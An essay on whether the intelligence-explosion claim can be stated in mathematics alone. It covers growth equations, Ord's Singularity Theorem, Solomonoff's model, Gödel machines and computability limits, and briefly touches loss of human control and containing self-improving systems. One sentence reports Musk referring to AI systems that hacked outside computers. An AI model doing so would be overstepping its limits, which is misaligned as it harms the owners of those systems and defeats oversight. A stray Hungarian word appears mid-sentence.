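# Can the claim of an intelligence explosion be stated in mathematics alone?

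## What the dispute is about

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems improve AI systems, so that their capability grows faster and faster. The feedback loop that would drive it, in which AI helps build its own successor, is called recursive self-improvement, and people may or may not still take part in it. Most writing on the subject is about whether and when an explosion will happen. This dispute is about whether the claim can be stated in mathematics alone. Some authors state it as a theorem about a number that grows by a fixed rule, without mentioning people. Others hold that the claim has no definite meaning, and so is neither true nor false, until someone describes the people who build the machines, use them, pay for them and try to stop them.

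How the claim is stated determines what could count as evidence. If it concerns only a growing number, a proof and some good measurements might settle it. If it also concerns people, assessing it also requires forecasting laws, budgets and rivalries, which a theorem about machines can't predict.

### Good, von Neumann and Vinge

The statistician I. J. Good used the word "explosion" early, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959). He wrote that once people have a good enough machine, they can use it to design a better one, and that an "explosion" will then clearly occur. He left open whether the result would be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race.

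The version that everyone quotes came six years later. The argument of Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
2. The design of machines is one of these activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
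4. An "intelligence explosion" follows, and human intelligence falls far behind.

Suppose people designed the first such machine. Since it designs better than they do, it can design a machine better than itself, and the same reasoning applies to its successor. This implies an endless series of improvements, but not how large they are or how long each one takes (the generation time). If each gain were half as large as the one before, all the later gains together would never exceed the first. Good's last step therefore needs premises about rates, which growth equations are meant to supply.

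Good's argument refers to people in two places. Human ability sets the threshold, since "ultraintelligent" means better than any human. Good also wrote that the machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The other founding remark does not involve intelligent machines. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary of his fellow mathematician, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about accelerating technology and changes in human life. These seemed to be approaching some "essential singularity in the history of the race", past which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. Von Neumann (1955) had already made a similar but milder point in *Can We Survive Technology?*, writing that even small technological changes profoundly transform political and social relationships.

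In complex analysis, an "essential singularity" is a point near which a function neither settles to a limit nor goes to infinity, but comes arbitrarily close to every value. A page later, Ulam described von Neumann's way of forecasting from history as a sort of "analytic continuation", a term from the same branch of mathematics for extending a function beyond the region where it was first defined. If either man meant "essential singularity" at all strictly, it suggests a loss of predictability more than a quantity that becomes infinite. The computer scientist Amnon Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, traced the metaphor to black holes, whose event horizons hide whatever lies beyond them, rather than to mathematics. He also wrote that von Neumann "forecasted" the singularity, which is a stronger claim than anything in Ulam's sentence. Ulam had doubts about formal forecasts of human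 affairs. He recalled that von Neumann's guesses about the Second World War were mostly right, but that the calamity he expected soon after it never came, and Ulam suspected that an "over-formalized game theory approach" was the reason.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge joined the two ideas. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he described the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He considered superhuman intelligence its essence, and noted that von Neumann still seemed to have ordinary progress in mind. Only one of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence relies on computers alone. The others are networks together with their users, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human mind.

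A technological singularity in Vinge's sense is a point in history after which human affairs change beyond prediction. Capability A(t) has a finite-time singularity at time T if, for every number L, A(t) passes L at some moment before T. Neither implies the other, because a curve that follows a known formula all the way up to T is highly predictable, and human affairs could become unforeseeable while every measured quantity stayed modest. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) counted nine meanings of the term in the literature and complained that readers took the technological singularity to involve a mathematical one and then dismissed it as unphysical. One of the nine was infinite progress in finite time, which he noted few people, if any, found plausible.

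### A quantity, its growth and a break in history

Eden, Steinhart and colleagues introduced *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), a collection of essays on the technological singularity, which they described as an event or phase that will radically change human civilization. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad uses a three-part analysis taken from them. On this analysis, a singularity hypothesis consists of a quantity, a claim that the quantity will grow at an accelerating rate, and a claim that this growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history.

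The quantity that is supposed to grow depends on a concept of intelligence and a way to measure it, even though it looks like a matter for mathematics. Thorstad chose the general intelligence of artificial agents as this quantity. He granted for the sake of argument that the concept makes sense, though he knew that several philosophers doubt it. Plotting its growth also requires a capability measure, a rule that assigns a number to how capable a system is.

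Accelerating growth looks even more mathematical, but the claim has to specify whether the growth is relative or absolute, a distinction Thorstad draws. A quantity that goes from 1 to 2 and then from 2 to 4 has constant relative growth, because it doubles each time, but its absolute growth accelerates. Exponential growth therefore accelerates only in the absolute sense, and it can be slow. Intelligence growing at 2 per cent a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, compared with twenty years if it doubled every two years. Most authors have therefore assumed faster growth, usually hyperbolic, which reaches a finite-time singularity.

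The discontinuity is harder to state mathematically. Thorstad describes it as a break beyond which "our fate depends largely on how we interact with artificial agents". One can try to replace this description with a number. Thorstad cites authors who ask for machines two or three orders of magnitude above the human level, and the philosopher David Chalmers, who defends the hypothesis and considers a machine as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. "A(t) exceeds a thousand times the human level" is a valid mathematical condition, but it does not imply that people lose control of their affairs when a machine meets it. That conclusion requires a premise about what such a machine could do to people and what they could do in return. Thorstad's quotation of Good ends before the proviso about control.

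Eden's 2016 version also raises a problem with the quantity. He listed superintelligence as a separate component, alongside acceleration and discontinuity, and argued that IQ scores become meaningless for minds orders of magnitude beyond ours. If he is right, IQ can't measure intelligence in the range where the explosion is supposed to happen.

### The word in 2026

In 2026 heads of AI companies began to use "singularity" to describe the present. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said on 20 May that humanity stood "in the foothills of the singularity", with current AI agents as a dress rehearsal. Elon Musk posted "We are in the Singularity" on 22 July, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said much the same on a podcast three days later. Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, found a different position behind each remark. Hassabis places the event in the future. According to Live Science's *Elon Musk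 and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, Musk was referring to AI systems that had hacked outside computers and completed unsolved mathematics. Altman described a condition we already live in, though in his June 2025 essay he had written only of a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". On 22 November Musk wrote, in a post that Mint quotes, that "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived", which is a claim about the level AI has reached rather than its growth.

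None of these remarks includes a quantity or a rate, so it is hard to say what would refute them. The neuroscientist Anil Seth told Live Science that from any point on an exponential curve, what lies ahead looks impossibly steep and what lies behind looks flat, so feeling that we are at a turning point is not evidence that we are. However, I don't see a similar way to dismiss the practical question.

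In July, more than 1,100 researchers at leading AI companies asked governments to prepare ways of slowing frontier development, for use if automated AI research starts to compound faster than institutions can track it. Whoever designs such a mechanism has to choose what triggers it, and the signatories' condition compares the growth rate of AI research with the human capacity to track it.

### What "purely mathematical" can mean

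People who call the claim mathematical may mean any of these:

- Proof: the claim follows from axioms alone, as a theorem does.
- Definition: one can state the claim without mentioning people, whether or not anyone can prove it.
- Measured model: equations express the claim, and someone has estimated their parameters from data.

These are easy to separate. For example, the variables in a standard model of an epidemic count people, so the model fails the test of definition. It still has a provable threshold above which an outbreak grows, and measurement determines whether a given disease is above it.

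*The Singularity Theorem* offers a case from the present subject.

The theorem appears in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) and concerns a quantity A that rises in discrete steps. If the steps meet two conditions, infinitely many of them occur before a finite date, and A grows past every finite level. A can rise very quickly per step and still not reach a singularity if the generation time does not shrink as required. The theorem is proved and its terms are defined, but measurement is needed to determine whether AI research meets its conditions. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) treats the timing as random and derives exact laws for it, but its starting model uses other researchers' estimates of a parameter, r.

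Much of the dispute comes from confusing these senses. Proving a theorem about A does not show that an explosion will occur. The parameters do need data, but it doesn't follow that the definition needs people.

### Which people a model might leave out

A closed model has variables only for machines and physical resources. An open model also has variables for people or institutions, such as researchers, users, voters or rivals. Open models can be as mathematical as closed ones. Sandberg reviews one by the economist Michael Kremer in which technology advances faster when there are more people to have ideas, and it too ends in a finite-time singularity.

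"People" covers several groups, and omitting each has a different drawback. Researchers choose problems, run experiments and judge results, so leaving them out of a model means assuming that the loop runs unattended. Shivam describes an Anthropic experiment in which AI agents closed 97 per cent of the available performance gap on a safety-research problem, where two human researchers had closed 23 per cent in about a week. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric.

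Users pay for the next system and decide what counts as a useful one. In Vinge's network scenario, they are part of the superhuman entity, so a model that leaves them out describes a different event. Institutions such as governments and courts can slow or stop the loop from outside.

Vinge's case that the singularity is inevitable rests on a premise about rivalry between people. He argued that if the singularity can happen, it will, because the competitive advantage of automation is so compelling that a country which forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the July statement, made a similar claim when he wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

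A closed model may also include human research implicitly. Constants fitted to past progress in AI are based on years in which people did most of the research, and they may change once people stop doing it.

### Three positions

Some people argue that a self-contained mathematical model can capture the claim. They choose a measure of capability, state how each generation of systems affects the next, and derive what follows. Some of them use growth equations, and others use computability theory, the study of what programs can and cannot do in principle. Opponents argue that the claim must include people. They say such a derivation is about a symbol, which describes nothing in history until someone specifies who builds the systems and who responds to them. A middle position keeps the equations but includes people as variables, such as the number of researchers or the supply of human labour.

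The first disagreement is about measurement. A closed model needs a numerical measure of capability that does not depend on human judges, human tasks or comparison with human performance, and it is not obvious that such a measure exists.

They also disagree about whether the AI research loop includes a step that only people can do. Such a step would be a human bottleneck, limiting the speed of the whole process however fast the machines become. If no such step remains, the case for leaving researchers out of the mathematics is much stronger, though leaving out users, institutions and adversaries would still need a separate argument.

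They also draw different lessons from what mathematics has done elsewhere. Physicists can calculate a nuclear chain reaction without mentioning governments, but not whether anyone will set one off over a city. Mathematicians have found ways to measure gerrymandering, the drawing of electoral districts to favour one party, even though it is entirely a human activity. Whether their measurements can settle what counts as an unfair map is a separate question.

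## The case for mathematics alone: growth equations

In *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, Kendiukhov (2020) expressed the closed position as growth equations for A, the capability of AI systems. His model describes "solely the dynamics of artificial intelligence" and leaves out population, capital and the rest of the economy. He distinguished a weak singularity, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, from a strong one, a finite-time singularity.

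The strong version is easier to state than the weak one, although it sounds more extravagant. The weak version compares machines with a human level, and people disagree about where that level is. The strong version avoids this disagreement, because if A passes every finite number before some date, it also passes the human level, wherever that is set. This is probably the best reason to look for a finite-time singularity in the equations, even if none will ever happen.

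### The power law

The usual rule is a power law:

dA/dt = kA^r

The left side is the speed at which capability grows. The constant k sets the overall pace, and r measures how strongly present capability feeds back into growth. With r = 0 there is no feedback. Doubling A doubles the speed of growth when r = 1 and quadruples it when r = 2. Every case in the table starts at A = 1, with k = 0.1 a year.

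| r | A after 5 years | A after 9 years | A after 20 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 1.90 | 3.00 | straight line |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.10 | 4.00 | grows as the square of time |
| 1 | 1.65 | 2.46 | 7.39 | exponential |
| 1.1 | 1.67 | 2.57 | 9.31 | infinite at year 100 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 10.00 | none | infinite at year 10 |

For r = 2, the rule implies that 1/A falls by 0.1 every year. It starts at 1, so A = 1/(1 − 0.1t), and 1/A reaches zero after ten years. A reaches 100 at year 9.9 and 1,000 at year 9.99. The first doubling takes five years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into the ten years.

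Below r = 1, A still grows without limit, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling. At r = 1, the percentage rate is constant. Above 1, if A starts at 1, it reaches a singularity after 1/(k(r − 1)) years, which is five years for r = 3 and a thousand for r = 1.01. Sandberg surveyed models ranging from conceptual sketches to detailed models of economic growth and found a similar pattern, in which even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth.

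*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, derives r from an economic model of research. Extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work, so output rises only as labour to some power λ, which is at most 1. Good ideas also get harder to find as technology advances, which the exponent β represents. Economists usually assume that people supply the labour. If AI systems supply all of it instead, and a more efficient AI does proportionally more work on the same chips, then r = 1 + λ − β. A singularity requires r to exceed 1, so λ must be larger than β, meaning that the extra labour must outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Ord points out that A measures efficiency in this derivation, so it is strictly the supply of labour that explodes, not intelligence.

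### Which rules reach infinity

Nothing about AI requires the rule to be a power of A. Let dA/dt = f(A), for any function f that stays positive. The time A needs to climb a small distance dA is dA/f(A), and adding up these times from the starting level A₀ to infinity gives the date of the singularity:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

A reaches infinity only if this integral converges, and the integral's value is the time at which that happens. Ord calls convergence the blow-up condition, and Kendiukhov had written down the same integral six years earlier. With f(A) = 0.1A² and A₀ = 1, the integral equals 10, as in the table. With f(A) = 0.1A, it diverges, because each tenfold increase in A takes another 23 years and reaching infinity would take infinitely many of them.

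The függvény f(A) = A log A lies between these two cases. It grows faster than A, so capability grows super-exponentially and eventually overtakes every exponential. But the time needed to reach a level A increases as log log A, which rises extremely slowly but without limit, so there is no singularity. Starting from A = 2, with a factor of 0.1 in front as before, capability is about 6.6 after ten years and about 5 × 10⁴⁴ after fifty. If the logarithm is squared, giving 0.1A(log A)², capability becomes infinite after about 14 years from the same start.

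Ord suggests that A log A might apply if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rises in proportion to the logarithm of that number. Ray Kurzweil, who did most to popularise the technological singularity, preferred this form because, as Ord reports, he couldn't see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge.

Under the power law, all super-exponential growth is singular, meaning that it reaches infinity in finite time. This result comes from the choice of formula, and anyone who infers a singularity from an accelerating growth rate relies on it. Still, Ord concedes that the gap between exponential and singular growth is narrow when time is continuous. The gap becomes much wider when improvement comes in steps.

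### Cycles and generation time

When a microphone is too close to a speaker, sound loops between them and gets louder each time. If they are thirty metres apart, the volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second long, and a continuous equation describes the growth well enough. An AI system that helps to train its successor also works in steps, but each step can take months or years.

If the improvement in the r = 2 example arrives once a year, each year's level is the previous year's level plus a tenth of that level's square. The continuous curve is infinite at year 10, but with yearly steps A is only about 6.1 by then. No rule of this kind can reach infinity by any date if every cycle takes a year, because only finitely many cycles come before that date and each adds a finite amount. This is not very reassuring, though, because the same sequence passes 58 at year 13 and 16,000 at year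 15, and reaches about 26 million at year 16.

Ord then lets the generation time, a term he borrows from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions, vary from cycle to cycle. The nth cycle takes a time Tₙ. His Singularity Theorem, whose two conditions the previous section left unstated, holds that A has a finite-time singularity if and only if both of these are true:

- The generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many cycles fit into a finite time. Ord calls this the Zeno condition.
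- The gains from the cycles add up to infinity, so that A has no ceiling. This is the boundlessness condition.

The proof is short. If the times add up to infinity, only finitely many cycles finish before any given date, so A is still finite at that date. If the gains have a finite total, A stays below a fixed level however many cycles finish. If the times have a finite total and the gains add up to infinity, infinitely many cycles finish by a finite date, and A passes every level before that date.

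Suppose the first cycle takes a year, each later cycle takes half as long as the one before, and every cycle adds 1 to A. A becomes infinite after two years, even though the gains never grow. If the cycles instead take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, there is no singularity, however large the gains, because those fractions add up to infinity. Good's argument leaves open the possibility that each gain is half the previous one. Such gains fail the other condition because their sum is finite, and *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) uses them as an example of diminishing returns.

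By the theorem, the doubling time of A can shrink to zero without a singularity, contrary to a common reading of the growth curves. The doubling time depends on both the length of a cycle and the size of its gain. If each cycle takes a year and the gains get large enough, the doubling time goes to zero, but the generation time stays at one year and there is no singularity.

Ord's most extreme pair of examples shows that the line between growth with a singularity and growth without one is sharp, but can matter little. In the first, the nth cycle takes 1/n of a year and multiplies A by 2 to the power A. This has no singularity, yet if A starts at 1, it has 620 digits after four cycles, a little over two years in. In the second, the nth cycle takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 of a year, and adds only 1/n to A. This has a singularity, but only after about a century, and A needs more than 10⁴²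 cycles to reach 100. A government would have far more reason to worry about the first example, even though it has no singularity.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can approach zero. An AI system might rewrite the software tools around itself in seconds, but those tools are only a small part of what makes it good at AI research. Better pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades. If the generation time reaches a minimum, growth slows to linear if each cycle adds a fixed amount, or to exponential if each adds a fixed percentage. Growth could still be fast, since a one-day cycle that adds 10 per cent would multiply A by about 10¹⁵ in a year.

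He therefore expects any explosion to pass through several phases. Growth starts as an exponential at the speed of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, cycles get shorter and growth becomes super-exponential. It then settles into a much faster exponential at machine speed, and flattens out as A approaches some limit.

### Solomonoff's model

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff worked out an early version of this process. In Ord's retelling, computing speed first doubles in two years. By then AI systems do the research, and they work twice as fast because they run on the new machines. The next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … = 4, speed becomes infinite after four years. This model passes Ord's test because each cycle is shorter than the last.

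Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used a pair of equations and not this series. Let c be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, with c = 1 at the start. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, and R the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Then:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = ac

In the first equation, spending adds researchers, and it adds more of them when computing is cheap. In the second, computing gets cheaper faster when there are more researchers. Solomonoff set a at 0.1733, so that a community of constant size would halve the cost of computing every four years. Together the equations give dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + R, and the c² term produces a singularity for any positive R. At R = 1, a year's spending at the initial prices would buy machines equal to the whole human community, and the singularity arrives in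 about four and a half years. Cutting that spending to a hundredth delays the singularity only to about twenty-one and a half years.

Solomonoff guessed that in 2025, forty years after he wrote, the computing power of ten thousand human brains would cost 100 million dollars. Spending ten million dollars a year from then on would lead to what he called the "infinity point" about eleven years later. He remarked that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down, and he forecast only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold by then. In his equation, c reaches 100 about six weeks before the infinity point, so the forecast hardly depends on whether the equation holds in those last six weeks.

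It depends much more on computing continuing to get cheaper. Solomonoff noted that this had so far required a series of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to large-scale integrated circuits, and that he had only faith, based on past performance, that more would follow those already in sight. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, later showed that the cost trend need not be exponential. According to Ord, it is enough if the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, but not if it is only n times as fast. This is because the cycle times shrink as 1/n² in the first case, which gives a finite sum, and as 1/n in the second, which does not.

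### From theorems to meters

In *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) tried to connect equations like these to quantities that data centre operators already record. They define an AI singularity as a capability I(t) becoming infinite in finite time, where its growth depends on compute, data, energy and capital as well as on I itself. Their definition also covers the case where capability stays finite but its growth rate becomes infinite at some threshold.

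Their basic theorem generalizes the power law to any growth rate that never falls below it. If capability always grows at least as fast as aI^p, for some fixed p above 1, it reaches infinity no later than I(0)^(1−p)/(a(p − 1)). With a = 0.1, p = 2 and I(0) = 1, this bound is again ten years. A companion theorem rules out a singularity when growth stays below a curve that fails the blow-up condition.

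The resources enter the equation through the exponent and through ceilings. To get the exponent, Jafari and colleagues add the feedback from better algorithms to the feedback through compute, data and energy. If the total is above 1, a singularity is possible unless a ceiling prevents it. Electrical power, cooling, memory and the bandwidth of data connections set the ceilings. For the power ceiling, Jafari and colleagues use Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. A facility with limited power can therefore erase only so many bits a second, and they assume that each erased bit contributes at most a fixed amount of learning.

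A power cap alone does not settle whether a singularity is possible. In their equation, growth is at most Φ(I) times the rate at which the hardware can process information, where Φ(I) measures how well a system of capability I turns processing into further capability. If Φ grows no faster than in proportion to I, a power cap rules out a singularity. If Φ grows as I², capability can become infinite in finite time on a constant supply of electricity. A power meter measures that supply but not Φ, which is what people arguing about an intelligence explosion would disagree about.

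Capital could in principle run away too, if each dollar invested earned more than the last. Jafari and colleagues show that this cannot happen once companies face limits on borrowing and rising prices for chips and power. Capital then grows at most exponentially. This part of the framework is not entirely closed, because capital grows out of sales and loans, and so the equations must include customers and lenders, if only as coefficients.

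The theorems for dI/dt are sound and mostly standard. The framework around them has some problems, which a reader can check with short calculations:

- Its capability scale measures how far losses on benchmark tasks have fallen towards an irreducible minimum. If the minimum really is irreducible, the scale has a highest possible score, and I can't go to infinity on it. Only the second kind of singularity is left, infinite speed at a finite level.
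- Its test for a runaway estimates p from the slope of log growth against log capability, and checks whether it exceeds 1. This slope depends on where the scale has its zero, which the framework places at a chosen reference date. Exponential growth has a slope of exactly 1. If one adds 1 to every score, the slope is above 1 at every date, and there is still no singularity.
- In one worked case, capital explodes at a finite date, and they conclude that capability stays finite if its own feedback is at most linear. But dI/dt = I/(10 − t) has linear feedback, and if I starts at 1 the solution is 10/(10 − t). That is the r = 2 curve from the table.

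None of this affects the basic theorem, and one could repair the scale and the test. The last problem shows that two different mechanisms, strong feedback within AI research and runaway growth in an outside resource, can produce the same curve, so even a perfect record of I(t) would not reveal which one was at work.

### Exponential growth is not a singularity

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher who doubts that a runaway will happen, opened his 2016 article with two "mathematical quibbles". The function 1/(1 − t) has a singularity at t = 1, while 2^t has none. Many people who predict a technological singularity argue only for exponential growth, so the mathematical term does not fit their prediction. Ed Felten made a similar point in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, written for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Exponential growth, such as that of a bank account earning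 1 per cent interest, is common and has no special moment. Felten knew of no theoretical basis for expecting a literal singularity, and added that virtually nothing in nature or society grows super-exponentially.

Both are right that exponential growth is not enough, and it is a mistake to extend Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, and call the result a singularity. But the objection does not apply to the equations above, in which a singularity requires faster than exponential growth. Solomonoff, for instance, starts from an exponential trend in computing costs and derives faster growth because in his model the machines join the research. Whether or not its premises hold, the model provides the kind of theoretical basis that Felten found lacking.

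Felten also wrote that even ordinary super-exponential growth does not produce a literal singularity. This is true if A grows at the rate A log A, but false if it grows at the rate A². In a comment under Felten's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano disagreed with him about whether anything grows super-exponentially. Christiano wrote that population once grew at 0.001 per cent a year, then at 0.01, 0.1 and 1 per cent, and that almost every measure of human output has accelerated in the same way over the long run.

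Walsh's other quibble is that whether exponential growth counts as an explosion depends on the scale, since it becomes a straight line if we measure intelligence by its logarithm. Ord agrees about exponential and even super-exponential growth, but shows that a singularity remains on a logarithmic scale, because if A goes to infinity at year 10, so does log A. This gives the strong definition an advantage for anyone who wants a claim that does not depend on conventions. However, a singularity does not survive every change of scale, since some measures have a maximum, and choosing a capability measure raises problems of its own.

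A remaining objection is that infinite capability is absurd. Ord replies that he isn't sure anyone in the field expects it. People who use these models typically believe that the models stop matching reality some time before the singularity, just as the exponential model of population growth fails when food runs short. They claim that a hyperbola, the curve the power law gives for r above 1, fits a substantial part of the path better than an exponential does. In the r = 2 example, a ceiling at A = 1,000 would spoil the fit only in about the last four days of the ten years.

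The reply works, but if the infinity is only a figure of speech, "A passes every finite level" no longer holds, and A is no longer guaranteed to pass the human level wherever anyone puts it. The modeller must then argue that the ceiling is high enough for the event to matter. Ord lists several limits that could stop growth early, including those of silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data. "Singularity" may also mean something different in a model with a ceiling. In the logistic model, where growth starts out exponential and then levels off, *models of singularity extended abstract* (2011) places the singularity at the inflexion point, where growth begins to slow.

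### What the theorems leave to measurement

Each of these theorems is a conditional statement, and its proof is valid whatever A represents, even a bank balance. The closed position therefore doesn't need to refer to people at this stage. To apply the theorems to AI research, someone has to measure r, the shape of f, or the generation times.

The blow-up condition and both parts of Ord's theorem concern the whole future path of growth. A finite stretch of data can't settle whether they hold unless one assumes a formula for the rest. Suppose capability grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. If the pattern continues, A is about 310 times larger after a year, and there is still no singularity. A path that does lead to a singularity can also look much like one that doesn't. In the table above, r = 1 and r = 1.1 differ by less than 5 per cent after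 nine years, but only r = 1.1 leads to a singularity. Ord accepts that a measured r above 1 is some evidence for an explosion, but would also track generation times, and suggests that governments might require AI companies to report them.

Random variation makes it harder still. Kendiukhov added noise to the r = 2 equation and simulated it many times. With moderate noise, the explosion came at around period 26 in one run, 85 in another and 180 in a third, and in some runs it didn't come within the 200 periods he simulated. He also found that strong noise can make a hyperbolic trend look exponential.

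Kendiukhov put numbers into the noiseless version. He used processor performance, doubling every eighteen months, as his measure of AI and assumed that human intelligence was a hundred times greater. Growth is exponential while people do the engineering. Once AI matches human intelligence, after about ten years, it takes over the engineering and the rule becomes dA/dt = kA². The singularity follows about two years later, around 2030 if one counts from 2019. A tenfold error in that ratio moves the date by less than five years, but only because the model fixes the form of the equation in advance. Kendiukhov called the calculation an illustration and the date a lower bound. He also conceded that studying growth dynamics alone can't show whether a real change of regime will occur, because one also has to know what level of AI would cause it.

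World population is the best-known real case of a hyperbolic trend. The historical curve fitted well for centuries and pointed to a singularity in 2026. As *singularity as phase transition* (2011) reports, the trend broke down long before that date, mostly because fertility fell. The curve had no variable for how many children people would choose to have.

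## The case for mathematics alone: what computability theory proves

The growth equations describe how fast capability rises, but not what the machine does to raise it. In computability theory, the modeller can also state the claim without referring to people, by describing the machine and then trying to prove that it can or can't keep improving.

### A machine that proves its own improvements

Until now, wrote Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, people have had to invent better problem-solving programs and prove that they are useful. He designed the Gödel machine to do both jobs. Its starting program contains an ordinary problem solver, which may be a poor one, and a proof searcher. It also contains axioms that describe the hardware, the program itself, the environment and a utility function, which is the formula for what the machine should maximise. It improves itself as follows:

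1. The proof searcher generates possible rewrites of the program, along with attempted proofs about them.
2. It looks for a proof that switching to a rewrite now has higher expected utility than continuing the search.
3. When it finds one, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

Schmidhuber proved that every such rewrite is globally optimal, meaning that making it now is better than waiting for any alternative. The proof takes a few lines. The option of continuing the search already includes everything the searcher might find later, so the machine could not have proved that it should switch now if a better rewrite were worth waiting for.

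The theorem assumes that someone can write the utility function as a formula and that the axioms are consistent. Consistent axioms can still be false. If one of them states that a memory chip never fails, the machine may prove that a rewrite is optimal and then crash on a real chip. The machine also has to ignore any change it can't prove is an improvement, and Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some true statements will have no proof from its axioms. Schmidhuber isn't worried by this, because without a proof "humans cannot do much either". But people often adopt improvements without proof. AI companies, for example, train a new model and test whether it is better than the old one.

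The theorem doesn't imply any number of rewrites, or any size or speed of improvement, and this is the larger gap for a claim about an explosion. In an example Schmidhuber gives, the best strategy is to press a lever over and over, and the machine soon proves that it should stop preparing and do so. It has then improved itself optimally without an explosion.

In his survey *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) judged exhaustive searches of this kind infeasible in practice. He described an alternative, a system with enough scientific skill to engineer and test its own replacement, but considered it an open problem whether any system can deliberately invent one more capable than itself. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) conjectures that a system can keep improving itself without human intervention only if its first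 version can examine itself in a specified way. Even if the conjecture is true, it gives only a necessary condition.

### Can a machine build one of a higher class?

Selmer Bringsjord, a logician and AI researcher at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, used computability theory to argue the opposite. Computability theory sorts machines into classes by the problems they could solve with unlimited time and memory. Ordinary computers are in the class of Turing machines. No Turing machine can solve the halting problem, the problem of determining whether any given program will ever stop. A machine that could solve it would belong to a higher class.

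Bringsjord's 2012 argument was a response to Chalmers's defence of the singularity. As Chalmers reports it in *The Singularity*, the argument is that AI is at the Turing level and a Turing-level system can never create a system above that level. It concludes that AI systems can never reach an intelligence far beyond ours, however many generations of them build one another.

The step about creation is correct if a machine can create only by writing programs. Suppose a Turing machine wrote a program that solved the halting problem. A single Turing machine could then run the first machine, followed by the program it wrote, and so solve the halting problem, which no Turing machine can do.

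The conclusion also assumes that far greater intelligence means a higher computability class, which Chalmers rejects. If human minds are at the Turing level, then so are those of mice, apes and Einstein, and nothing suggests that Einstein was near the top of that level. Faster chips, better algorithms and more copies all leave a system in the same class, so none of the growth described in the previous section requires a higher one.

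In an interview for Mind Matters' *What AI Machines Won't Be Able to Achieve* (2022), Bringsjord said that without a higher class only speed is left, and that speed is not why anyone considers Aristotle clever. But a better algorithm can make one chess program far stronger than another on the same laptop. Speed also matters if the explosion is in the amount of research done per year.

Bringsjord's second argument is that human minds are above the Turing level. He told Mind Matters that mathematicians reason about infinite sets, and that an infinite object can't go into an algorithm. However, their proofs about infinite sets are finite, and computers check such proofs routinely. He also offered as evidence that no machine could turn a given sentence into a coherent 500-word story, but chatbots now do this. Chalmers adds that if human minds do exceed the Turing level, some natural process must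 make this possible, and engineers could try to build it into an AI.

### How much information a sealed program can gain

The most precise limit applies to a program that receives no outside input. The algorithmic information in a string of bits, or its Kolmogorov complexity K, is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros contains very little, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly contain about a million bits.

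Let p be a deterministic program with no input. To reconstruct its exact state after t steps, one needs only p, the number t and the instruction "run this for t steps and print the state". Writing down t takes about log₂ t bits, so:

K(state after t steps) ≤ K(p) + log₂ t + small terms

The small terms cover the instruction and a marker for where the number t ends. A program that runs a billion steps a second for thirty years takes about 10¹⁸ steps, and log₂ of that is about 60. Apart from the small terms, its state therefore gains at most about 60 bits, less than a computer normally uses to store a ten-letter word. This is true however thoroughly the program rewrites itself, because the first version already determines every later one. *Semi-Countable Sets and their Application to Search Problems* (2019) describes deterministic computation as generating information at logarithmic speed.

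*Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) concludes that a fixed, closed program can't have open-ended intelligence. The paper accepts that a short program can produce endless apparent complexity, but it requires each extension of the system to add information that could not have been compressed into the system's history. The bound rules this out for a closed program, so the paper assumes much of its conclusion by setting this requirement.

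If that requirement holds, the system must interact with a world, and some computer scientists treat such interaction as a form of computation in its own right. Yampolskiy left open whether a sealed system can improve itself recursively. He noted that the answer matters for safety because it affects how researchers can contain early systems while experimenting on them.

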